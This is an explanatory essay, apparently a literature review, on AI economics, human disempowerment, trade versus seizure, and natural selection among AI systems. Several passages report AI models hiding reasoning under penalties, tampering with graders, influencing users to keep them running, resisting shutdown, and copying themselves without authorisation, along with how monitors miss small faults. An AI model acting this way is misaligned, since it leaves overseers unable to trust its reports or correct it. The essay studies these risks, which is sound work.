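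A public investment fund would not do this by itself. If it paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would grow by 15 percent and fall behind as private owners do. But revenue from a tax on total wealth grows as fast as total wealth, even if people own very little.

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. They admit it would slow growth, but they think voters could accept it more easily than today, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to reward hard work. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones.

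The harder problem is that capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If investments return 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. At 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could move almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax, but they recognize that a country could gain enormously by refusing to join.

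Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates Trammell and Patel's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from their claim that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. The second claim needs its own defence, since governments could tax spending instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple model of an automated economy. But ownership and the political power that comes with it would still become more concentrated.

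Land can't move abroad, so governments can tax it without driving it away. But a land tax can't collect more than the rent, so Trammell and Patel think such taxes would do too little about inequality as long as natural resources earn only 5 percent of income. This limit matters less if the concern is that people will be priced out of land, because a land tax can raise more when machines bid up rents, and the government can give that money to the people facing the higher rents.

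### Whether old owners would capture new wealth

These calculations all assume that people's existing investments earn their full share of the growth. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that they won't, and compares human owners to Europe's landed aristocrats. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when industry was beginning to need huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

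One reason was that factories and railways became far more profitable than land, which had been the main source of wealth. AI could likewise make new kinds of capital far more profitable than today's assets. Index funds alone can't protect investors from this, because they cover established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones. Some of these grow with so little outside money that investors never get to buy much of them.

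Owners also struggle to price uses of their property that they don't understand. A landlord who knows how much wheat a field yields can set a rent that takes nearly all the farmer's surplus, but can't tell what a new kind of factory on that field will earn, so the factory's owner keeps more of the profit. Millidge expects independent AI agents to benefit from such underpricing and build up capital of their own, even if people own everything at the start.

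Millidge argues that even a 1 percent leak would compound until the original owners had almost nothing. How long this takes depends on what leaks:

- If people lose 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, the share halves in 69 rounds.
- If they lose 1 percent of newly created wealth, halving their share takes 138 doublings of the economy, which would make it more than 10^41 times as large.
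- If they lose half of newly created wealth, their share halves in fewer than three doublings.

A leak of 1 percent of new wealth would therefore be harmless in practice. But Millidge thinks established owners have probably captured less than half of new value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. If the economy doubled every ten years, a leak of that size would matter within a few decades.

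Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* dispute the history. One points out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this average leaves out the families that lost everything to revolution or land reform. Both sides may be right, because a class can lose its dominance while some of its members stay rich.

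Millidge thinks people might live far better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, a shift that could take decades or centuries. Their long-term survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much the systems' needs overlap with ours. Millidge would prevent the shift by forbidding AI that can replicate, trade and support itself independently, and thinks businesses have little reason to build such systems anyway. A commenter replies that businesses do have a reason, because an agent that can pursue long-term goals is worth more to an employer.

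### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

People would have some leverage over automation if it depended on their savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when that dependence ends. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like machinery. Automation can finance itself once this surplus is zero or more:

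B = σ_K Y_K + σ_Λ Y_Λ − T

- Y_K is the income from physical capital and Y_Λ is the income from artificial labour.
- σ_K and σ_Λ are the fractions of each income that its recipients save.
- T is the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep automating more tasks.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which capital earns 30, artificial labour 20 and human workers 50. Savers put aside 30 percent of the income from capital and artificial labour, and 10 percent of wages. If T, the saving that automation needs, is 18, then capital and artificial labour supply 15 of it, and automation still needs 3 of the 5 that workers save.

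Companies then automate more jobs, but the new systems work badly and output falls to 95. Capital earns 28.5, artificial labour 40 and workers 26.5. Even if T has risen to 20, savings from capital and artificial labour now come to 20.55, enough to pay for further automation. Automation can continue without workers' savings, even though it has shrunk the economy, because a larger share of income goes to the machines.

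After this point, workers couldn't stop automation by refusing to invest their wages, but they would not necessarily be poor. In the model, more artificial labour can raise total wages if it is a weak enough substitute for human labour. Even if total wages fall towards zero because so few jobs are left, average pay in those jobs can rise.

The model shows which inputs earn the income but not who owns them, so people could own every machine in a self-financing economy and live on the proceeds, or own none. Edhan and Hellman also keep saving rates fixed, but human owners who became very rich might spend a larger share of their income, which would delay when automation could finance itself.

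### Owning assets without controlling them

Human owners might keep legal title to everything but have little control over it. Millidge notes that shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and that someone who owns a tiny share of each of hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would know even more and act faster. They could reinvest all profits and pay no dividends. Shareholders would grow richer on paper, but they would have to sell shares to buy food, and if AI-run funds bought those shares, ownership would gradually pass to the funds.

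A comment under the LessWrong post on *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that shareholders who don't understand their companies still receive most of the surplus. They do, but auditors, judges and rival bidders help hold managers accountable, and people now do those jobs. If AI did them, owners would need AI that was loyal to them. Another commenter, replying to Millidge, thinks people with loyal AI would keep most of their capital, because they could hire AI as capable as any competitor's. The aristocrats might also have done better if a proportionate share of the industrialists had worked faithfully for them.

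Governments matter even more than companies, since they decide what owners may keep and what everyone else receives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could come to serve people less through many small changes that nobody planned. Companies that grow rich from AI could also use their money to influence the law in ways that make them richer.

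Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may be better off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. They compare a government funded mainly by AI revenue to "rentier states", which are funded by oil and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Redistribution could replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Such revenue doesn't have to ruin a democracy, since Norway remained democratic after it found oil. But Norway already had strong institutions, and its government still needs Norwegians to work.

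*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing, because some people would still own capital that pays them a large income. That is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor. It gives less reason to think that people without such capital would be protected, since the essay expects the owners to be a small fraction of humanity.

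Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, vote and protest, as American voters did when they rejected data centres in local ballots. This makes it less likely that people would lose influence without a fight, but they have to resist while governments still depend on them.

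Voters could demand a limit on AI's right to own assets, one of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues consider. Such a limit would not by itself keep people in control. A trust could name human beneficiaries but forbid them to spend the capital and leave every decision to an AI. All of its wealth would still belong to people on paper.

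## When taking resources pays more than trading

Trusts, taxes and land titles protect people only while somebody enforces them. An AI that could ignore the law, or an owner using one, could get land and energy by taking them. Trading with people would still be the better choice if

G > pV − C

- G is what the stronger party gains by trading with the weaker one.
- V is what it could make with the weaker party's resources.
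- p is the chance that an attempt to seize them succeeds.
- C is the cost of the attempt, including damage, retaliation and lost trade with others.

(The formula assumes that an attempt ends trade between the two, whether or not it succeeds.)

Comparative advantage doesn't settle this choice, because it compares trading only with not trading and assumes that both sides keep what they own.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which an AI gains far more by taking a person's resources than by trading. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. If the AI instead took the 10,000 joules the person would have used for the video, it would gain a thousand times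 as much energy as the trade saves it, enough to make 500 videos.

The essay adds that if the person could make 100 videos and the world lasted only a day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in 50,000 of success. That figure leaves out the trade the AI would lose. It would give up 1,000 joules in gains from trade for a chance at a million, so it would need odds better than one in 1,000, and better still if it would be punished for failing.

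Countries rarely face such a one-sided choice. Few are better than their neighbours at everything, and much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invasion damages. An AI that wanted bare land or sunlight would lose less by fighting, because fighting over a field doesn't reduce the sunlight it receives.

The stronger party could also buy the resources. Suppose a village's land is worth $1,000 to an AI company and $300 to the villagers, and the company gains $50 from its ordinary trade with them. If the company is certain to succeed in seizing the land and doing so costs $200, it gains $800. It would prefer ordinary trade only if seizure cost more than $950.

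Any sale price between $300 and $1,000 would leave both sides better off, but the company won't pay more than seizure would cost. If seizure costs $600, the villagers can get up to that amount. If it costs only $200, they can get at most $200, and they would be wise to accept, because otherwise they would lose the land and get no payment. That sale would be peaceful, but it would leave the villagers at least $100 worse off.

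This weakens the protection that landowners get from rising rents. In the example based on Korinek's model, the rent on a plot rises fiftyfold and human landowners become rich. But the higher rent also makes their land far more tempting to seize, so defences that were good enough before may no longer be.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect AI to take what it wants often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks they misunderstand why, because ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that $3 worth of sugar would feed a million ants for a day, and that for about $5 they might clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor. Nobody can get this work by force, since killing ants yields only their dirt and a few crumbs.

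By her account, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise anything in return. If ants could understand even a very simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both they and the householder would gain. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain. AI could talk to people, and people can keep agreements, so ants are a poor model for humans facing AI.

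Critics reply that even if the two sides can communicate, the stronger one must also have no cheaper way of getting the work done. If a small robot could clean the cafeteria for $1 a day, nobody would pay the ants even the $3 they need for sugar. People might also breed ants that ate less, much as they bred wolves into dogs. Beekeepers already breed bees, move their hives, take their honey and feed them corn syrup instead. An AI could replace its human partners with machines, or alter people until they were cheaper to keep. Grace accepts that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can.

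Her argument is a good answer to the claim that a weaker party has nothing to offer, but it doesn't show that trading with that party would remain worthwhile. If AI found a cheaper substitute for everything people do, G would fall to zero. People would then be safe only if seizing their resources cost more than the resources were worth. Most ants survive because killing them isn't worth the effort. People rarely bother to kill ants in a forest, but they poison the ones in the kitchen and build houses on top of nests.

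Bargaining under threat can also leave the weaker party with very little. If poisoning the ants costs $20 and they offer to leave for $1, a householder could save $19 by paying them. But if the householder threatened to poison the ants and they believed it, they would leave for nothing.

### Buying and seizing land in North America

The United States began by buying Native land. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, explain that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying was cheaper than seizing. It had little money and no standing army, and it feared that Native nations would side with a European power. Native fighters were also formidable, partly because a bow was more accurate than a gun and quicker to reload. A 1790 law made purchases of Native land valid only under a public treaty. Thomas Jefferson preferred to send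 troops against encroaching settlers, writing in 1792 that a war with Native nations over the encroachments would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

In a 1994 article, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied how long this lasted. They found frequent treaties and few battles until about 1830, then a shift towards warfare, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, *Raid or Trade?*. As The American Conservative describes it, they argued that the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* links the change to the standing army that the United States created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Once taxpayers paid for the soldiers, seizing land became much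 cheaper for the people who gained from it.

The land was also becoming more valuable to the newcomers. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, prospectors found gold on Cherokee land, and railway companies wanted routes to the Pacific. Carlos and colleagues found that Native people were more likely to lose a county in a given decade if the surrounding counties were densely settled. In Michigan, where the soil and climate attracted fewer settlers, officials pressed Native people to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 did. Some of those who stayed saved the money they received for ceded land and bought land with it at public sales.

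Counting treaties overstates how voluntary the early period was. Carlos and colleagues see no sharp line between free exchange and theft in these agreements, because all the negotiations took place under the threat of war. Some counties changed hands by treaty as many as five times, often after the United States had broken earlier terms. Carlos and colleagues also cite a textual analysis showing that the treaties' terms became harsher over the nineteenth century, as Native nations' alternatives got worse. This is roughly what the village example predicts, since the weaker side has to accept worse terms as seizure gets easier. But nearby settlement may also have raised the price of Native land, and Carlos and colleagues say more research is needed on who gained most.

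The Cherokee lost their land despite being productive and using the courts. They were farmers who grew more than they needed, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Three years later, a group of Cherokee, acting without the nation's authority, signed a treaty giving up the land. The federal government said it could not protect those who remained, and the army marched them to Oklahoma.

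The government also struggled to restrain its own citizens. In 1807 Congress allowed troops to remove squatters, but officials rarely used this power, and by 1841 squatters had the right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price. In California, federal negotiators signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have left Native nations about 8.5 million acres, but the Senate rejected them. One of California's senators said that once mining on the reservations paid better than mining elsewhere, the whole US Army couldn't keep miners out. An agreement between people and one AI company would have the same weakness if the company's competitors could ignore it.

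Native nations lost most of their land but did not die out, although reservations are still among the poorest communities in the United States. Their history is strong evidence that a stronger party can switch from buying to taking as costs change, but it gives less support to the forecast of human extinction. The comparison with superintelligence is also imperfect because the newcomers were human, with the same bodily needs as their neighbours and some sense of obligation to them.

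### Trade that strengthens one population against another

Trade can harm outsiders even when nobody seizes anything. In *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (2005), the economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren modelled how modern humans might have displaced the Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and Asia for some 200,000 years and hunted many of the same animals.

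The model described in The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) tracks fertility, deaths, hunting efficiency, the mix of skilled and unskilled hunters, and skill at making things among humans and Neanderthals. The researchers first gave both groups the same abilities, except that only humans could specialise and trade. The best human hunters hunted full time, while the worst made clothes and tools and exchanged them for meat. This gave all the humans more to eat, so their population grew. Because the supply of game was limited, less was left for the Neanderthals, who died out after 2,500 to 30,000 years, depending on the numbers chosen.

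Trade could also make up for a biological disadvantage. When the researchers made Neanderthals the better hunters, humans still displaced them within 7,000 years in two of three simulations. In the third, both populations survived.

In a simplified example, a good human hunter can catch 6 kilograms of meat in a full day and a poor one 2, and each needs half a day's work on clothes and tools. If both do everything for themselves, they catch 3 + 1 = 4 kilograms. If the good hunter hunts all day and the poor one makes clothes and tools for both, they catch 6 kilograms. Two Neanderthals who hunt 20 percent better than these humans but don't specialise catch only 4.8.

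If catches fall in proportion to the amount of game, and each pair needs 3 kilograms a day to keep its population steady, humans can maintain their numbers with 50 percent of the original game left, while Neanderthals need 62.5 percent. In Tilman's terms, trade has given humans the lower R*, so they keep multiplying until there is too little game to sustain the Neanderthals.

The archaeological evidence for the model is weak. In a press release on Newswise, Shogren points to materials that early modern humans brought from far away, and says the evidence doesn't support trade or a formal division of labour among Neanderthals. But *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* reports that evidence of extensive networks is scarce and that most stone moved only locally or regionally. Its example of stone that travelled 600 to 700 kilometres dates from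 long after the Neanderthals had gone. *Prehistoric Perspectives on “Others” and “Strangers”* reports that both Neanderthals and modern humans in the Middle East sometimes used stone from distant sources. Distant stone also doesn't prove trade, since people may have carried it themselves.

Econlib (2005) complained that the paper had too much mathematics for the amount of convincing evidence. The range of 2,500 to 30,000 years is also so wide that it would fit almost any plausible date for the Neanderthals' extinction. In *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade* (2006), the same three economists acknowledged that their earlier model did not explain why only one species traded. They suggested that speech and trade had each encouraged the other.

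Other models produce the same extinction without trade. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) reports that the biologists Oren Kolodny and Marc Feldman simulated only population sizes and migration, giving neither species an advantage. In most runs, Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years of modern humans' arrival. But Kolodny and Feldman assumed that one of the two species had to disappear.

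Chu (2022), in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, attributes the outcome to fertility and to how the two groups divided the land:

Z₁/Z₂ = (N₁/N₂)^φ

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the amounts of land the two groups hold, and N₁ and N₂ are their populations. If φ is 0, each group has half the land, whatever its population. If φ is 1, land is divided in proportion to population, so a growing group takes land from a shrinking one.

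Suppose one group would raise 10 percent more children than the other on the same land per head, and that labour and land matter equally for producing food. If φ is 0, which works like a secure border, the faster-growing group ends up 1.2 times as large as the other. At 0.5 it is 1.5 times as large, and at 0.9 it is 6.7 times as large. Both groups survive in all three cases, but the slower group dies out if φ is 1. In Chu's model, the security of land therefore determines whether a small disadvantage drives a group to extinction.

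We therefore can't conclude from the Neanderthal case that trade caused an extinction, but trade does benefit the people inside a trading network and can make them stronger competitors against everyone outside it. AI systems that specialised and traded with one another would likewise produce more from each acre and kilowatt-hour, so they could bid more for both, whether or not they also traded with people.

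### Why a powerful AI might respect property

Fighting uses up resources, so both sides may do better by avoiding it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this difficult. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals has strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has strong reason to resist. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first even though both would prefer peace.

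Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5 and the victim 0, and open conflict gives each side 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks.

Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People might then offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. If such trades added 4 to the value of peace, each side would get 7 if both stayed peaceful and only 5 by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking would still be the better response to an attack, so trade would make a stable peace possible but not guarantee it.

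They explain why some simpler measures would fail:

- Threatening an AI with punishment would add little deterrence if it already expected to be switched off.
- An AI could not rely on a promise never to switch it off, because people might break the promise as AI became more capable.
- A single contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

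Small, repeated trades are easier to enforce, and each one gives both sides a reason to preserve the relationship.

Salib and Goldstein don't regard these rights as a complete solution, and acknowledge that peace through trade requires people to have something valuable to offer. If AI learned to use human land so well that a successful attack was worth 50 instead of 5, trade worth 4 would no longer be enough. The rights would also let AI accumulate wealth lawfully, which is why others want to limit what it can own. The rights would therefore help most while AI was strong enough to do serious damage but still had a lot to lose in a fight.

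An AI may also need dependable rules for dealing with other AIs. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that the same rules could protect people. People would be like retirees in a foreign country, who don't need the locals to share their values as long as the locals obey the law and don't take their savings. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that it would be far better if AI wanted people to be happy. That is true, but law could still help if nobody knew how to give AI such values.

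An AI might also hold back to avoid setting a precedent. If it took property from people because they were weak, it would make it easier for a stronger AI to do the same to it. Suppose an AI has 99 units of wealth and people have 1. The AI gains 1 by taking that unit, but if doing so adds more than one percentage point to the chance that a later AI takes everything it has, its expected loss exceeds its gain. This calculation gives the AI a reason to spare human property only if other AIs would treat the seizure of that property as a precedent for seizing theirs.

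### Whether rules among AIs would include humans

Hanson's hope for a comfortable human retirement depends on robots using the same law with people as they use among themselves. They might do so partly because human and AI property would be hard to separate. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and used the same banks and land registries, seizing human property could disrupt AI businesses. An AI that had bought land from a person would also benefit from courts recognising the person's right to sell it.

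American history shows how a legal system can deal with that difficulty. Johnson and M'Intosh claimed the same land in Illinois. Johnson's claim rested on purchases from Native nations in 1773 and 1775, and M'Intosh's on a purchase from the federal government in 1818. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled for M'Intosh, holding that Native nations could occupy their land but not sell it to whomever they pleased. The ruling hurt some settlers who had bought from Native nations, but it didn't make settlers' property insecure in general. Carlos and colleagues find that settlers' property rights grew stronger as those of Native nations grew weaker.

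AI systems might also have ways of trusting one another that people can't use. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that can read each other's source code. Suppose two agents each run a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other would see the change and refuse to cooperate. This works even if they meet only once and have no court to enforce a deal. People have no source code to show, so AIs could use this method to cooperate with one another while excluding people.

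Simple pricing programs already provide an example of cooperation that benefits sellers at their customers' expense. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations after 2017. They leave open what legal institutions an economy of AI agents would need.

Rivalry among AIs could give people some leverage. A commenter on Hanson's essay argues that law would also have to prevent any one AI from gaining central power, and that this might be possible if many AIs competed with one another. Native nations had more bargaining power while European powers competed for the continent, because each wanted them as allies or feared them as enemies. They lost some of that leverage when France gave up its claims in 1763. People could similarly play AIs off against each other, but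 only while the AIs remained rivals and human support still made a difference.

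## Whether selection would make AI a rival or a partner

Competition among AI systems would also affect which kinds of AI become common. If systems that looked after people spread more slowly than systems that didn't, the first kind could become rare even if nobody wanted that. Whether this happens depends on whether AI systems evolve by natural selection, and on who or what does the selecting.

### What natural selection requires

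The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, take three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents.
3. Differential reproduction: some variants leave more offspring because of how they differ.

AI could meet these conditions at several levels:

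| | AI models | Running copies of a model | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Different designs and training | Different instructions, memories or permissions | Different products and methods |
| Inheritance | Developers build a new model from an older one | A copy passes its settings or notes to further copies | Firms keep their methods, and others imitate them |
| Differential reproduction | Developers build on some models and drop others | Some copies get more computing power to run on | Profitable firms expand and others close |

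Selection can't favour one AI copy over another if they are identical. If they differ, selection among firms can work against selection among copies. A copy that uses its computing power to copy itself may spread within a firm, but a firm that deletes such copies may outgrow one that keeps them. AI could also pass on what it learns during use, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out, whereas animals mostly have to wait for useful mutations.

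Meeting the three conditions shows little about how AI would behave, because many ordinary products meet them too. Manufacturers vary their videocassettes, base new ones on old ones and make more of those that sell.

### The case for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will make AI selfish. Companies and governments compete, so they adopt the most effective AI agents they can find and hand them more and more decisions. He expects those agents to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking", to "follow weak moral constraints", and to spread because they help their users win.

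Hendrycks also describes how selfish traits could spread without anyone choosing them. Developers train AI by rewarding answers that people believe are true. When AI knows more than people do, it can score better by telling them what they expect to hear. An AI might also stay in use by influencing its user to keep it.

Animals sometimes sacrifice their own interests to help others, mostly when the others are relatives or are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold for AI that is better than humans at every kind of thinking.

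Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* applies the argument to whole countries. In its example, AI runs two states whose people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful. It might conquer the first state and might eventually dispense with its own people.

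Like Hardin's slower depositor, the first state could fall far behind while its people kept getting richer. The example gives a reason to expect generous states to become relatively weak, but the argument that their people would die out needs a further step, such as conquest or a steep rise in the price of land and energy.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks bases his conclusion on blind selection in the wild, whereas people choose which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. The two argue that AI development is closer to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and this process meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

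Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid carriers that crash and partly because governments regulate airlines. But passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they bear the risk of a crash themselves. Customers have less reason to reject an AI service that harms somebody else, such as a tenant who can no longer afford the rent.

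Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since armies could breed it to kill. A domesticated population can also crowd out others without being aggressive, as cattle have crowded out wild animals. So their reply is much stronger against the fear of selfish AI than against the fear of competition for resources.

They agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human supervision and competes for computing power and money. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators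 need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by visible traits for millennia without knowing any genetics.

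Unlike dogs, AI systems may work out how their breeders' tests operate. When developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning, strong penalties led the models to hide it. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point, but breeders who select on test results could still spread whatever trait produces good results, including skill at gaming tests.

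Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry still considers today's AI fully domesticated, but he supports a ban on releasing agents that can replicate themselves. He also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations. This is less comforting for people, because self-sufficient AI would not depend on us as a parasite depends on its host.

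### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how selection among machines could impoverish people without any hostility. In the model, people own firms, which own the machines. Each machine's software divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people. The supply of electricity is fixed. Firms decide how much each machine gets and can unplug it, but they can't change its software.

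Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce three units. The best machine for people makes one copy, which replaces it, and two units of goods. A copying error then creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies and 1.99 units of goods. What happens next depends on what buyers know:

- If they understand every machine's software perfectly, the market can price the faulty machines at zero. A firm would then lose money by giving one enough electricity to make more than one copy, so the fault doesn't spread.
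- If they know nothing about the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty machines multiply by 1 percent per generation.
- If they see an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine makes, faults can still spread, however accurate the measure is.

As the machines multiply, each gets less electricity, until it can produce one copy of itself and nothing else. People are then left with no goods. Ely and Szentes prove that this is the only stable outcome unless transparency is perfect.

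Good monitoring isn't enough, because selection favours faults that are too small to notice. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies either way, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A normal machine never shows a reading above 1.1, so buyers scrap any machines made by one that does. A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies exceeds the limit 12.5 percent of the time, and its line shrinks by about 8 percent per generation. One that makes 1 percent too many exceeds it only 0.5 percent of the time, so its line still grows by about 0.5 percent per generation.

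The proof relies on the largest measurement errors being very rare. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching the machine that makes 1 percent too many copies, and its line would die out. Ely and Szentes's assumptions rule out that case.

The model also assumes that each machine loads its own software onto the machines it makes. If firms loaded a checked master copy instead, new machines would not inherit errors or other changes from the machines that made them. The model is therefore a strong argument for people keeping control of how AI is copied, but it is less useful for predicting what happens if they do.

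### How species trade

Selection can also favour helping another species. In the mid-1990s, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that many mutualisms work like markets, in which partners exchange goods and can choose whom to deal with. In 1998, Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema added the idea of comparative advantage to this account. Plants make sugar, and the fungi on their roots gather phosphorus from the soil. The plant and the fungus can both gain from trading sugar for phosphorus, even if one partner is better at obtaining each resource.

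Suppose a plant would use four units of sugar to obtain a unit of phosphorus by itself, while a fungus would use the equivalent of one unit of sugar to supply it. Both gain if the plant gives the fungus between one and four units of sugar for each unit of phosphorus. The amount falls towards one if many fungi compete for one plant, and rises towards four if many plants depend on one fungus.

Choosing partners keeps such exchanges stable, because a partner that gives little loses trade. Punishing such partners works too. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped the bacteria in some soybean root nodules from supplying nitrogen. The plants appeared to cut the oxygen supply to those nodules, and the bacteria there reproduced only about half as much as bacteria that supplied nitrogen.

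Mutualisms are most stable when neither partner can reproduce without the other. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal that humans and AI could one day become a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they merged to form the first complex cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* suggests this might begin if parents' AI devices passed their contents to their children's devices. The AI would then spread only as fast as the family did. Current AI does not depend on human reproduction to spread, since a company can run millions of copies of it.

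Mutualism breaks down when a partner can cheat unnoticed or no longer needs what the other offers. If a farmer fertilises the field and the plant can then get its phosphorus for half a unit of sugar, the plant gains nothing by giving the fungus a whole unit for it. AI would be in the plant's position once Korinek's exception for human labour no longer held.

Species that don't trade may still leave each other alone. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimming elsewhere is usually easier than fighting. Most of the time, people are indifferent to other species, such as plankton. Such peaceful relationships vastly outnumber exterminations, but their number is weak evidence about humans and AI, because people don't want most of what plankton live on. Indifference has been disastrous for rainforest animals whose land people did want. AI would avoid people only while moving elsewhere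 was easier than pushing them aside.

### When helping people would help AI spread

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would fulfil Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly because the machines needed them. Dependence alone isn't enough, because helpful AI also needs an advantage that its competitors don't share. If thriving humans benefit every AI, an AI that does nothing for them gets the same benefit without using resources to help.

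Lo and Zhao argue that the need to recover from shared failures could lead selection to favour AI that helps people. Copies of one AI may all rely on the same software, data centres and power supply, so one fault can stop them all. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people restore only the copies that have helped them, helping people makes a copy more likely to return after a failure.

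In the model, a lineage is a group of AI copies that share a way of behaving, and a generation is one cycle of training and use, lasting from about three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either helps people or is "self-directed", meaning it puts everything into its own replication. The table uses one of Lo and Zhao's settings, in which the number of self-directed copies doubles in a normal generation and helping reduces that growth by a tenth. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and no others.

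| Share of copies that help people | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Total growth after 19 normal generations and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | × 0 |
| Half | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | × 99,000 |
| All | × 1.8 | × 1 | × 71,000 |

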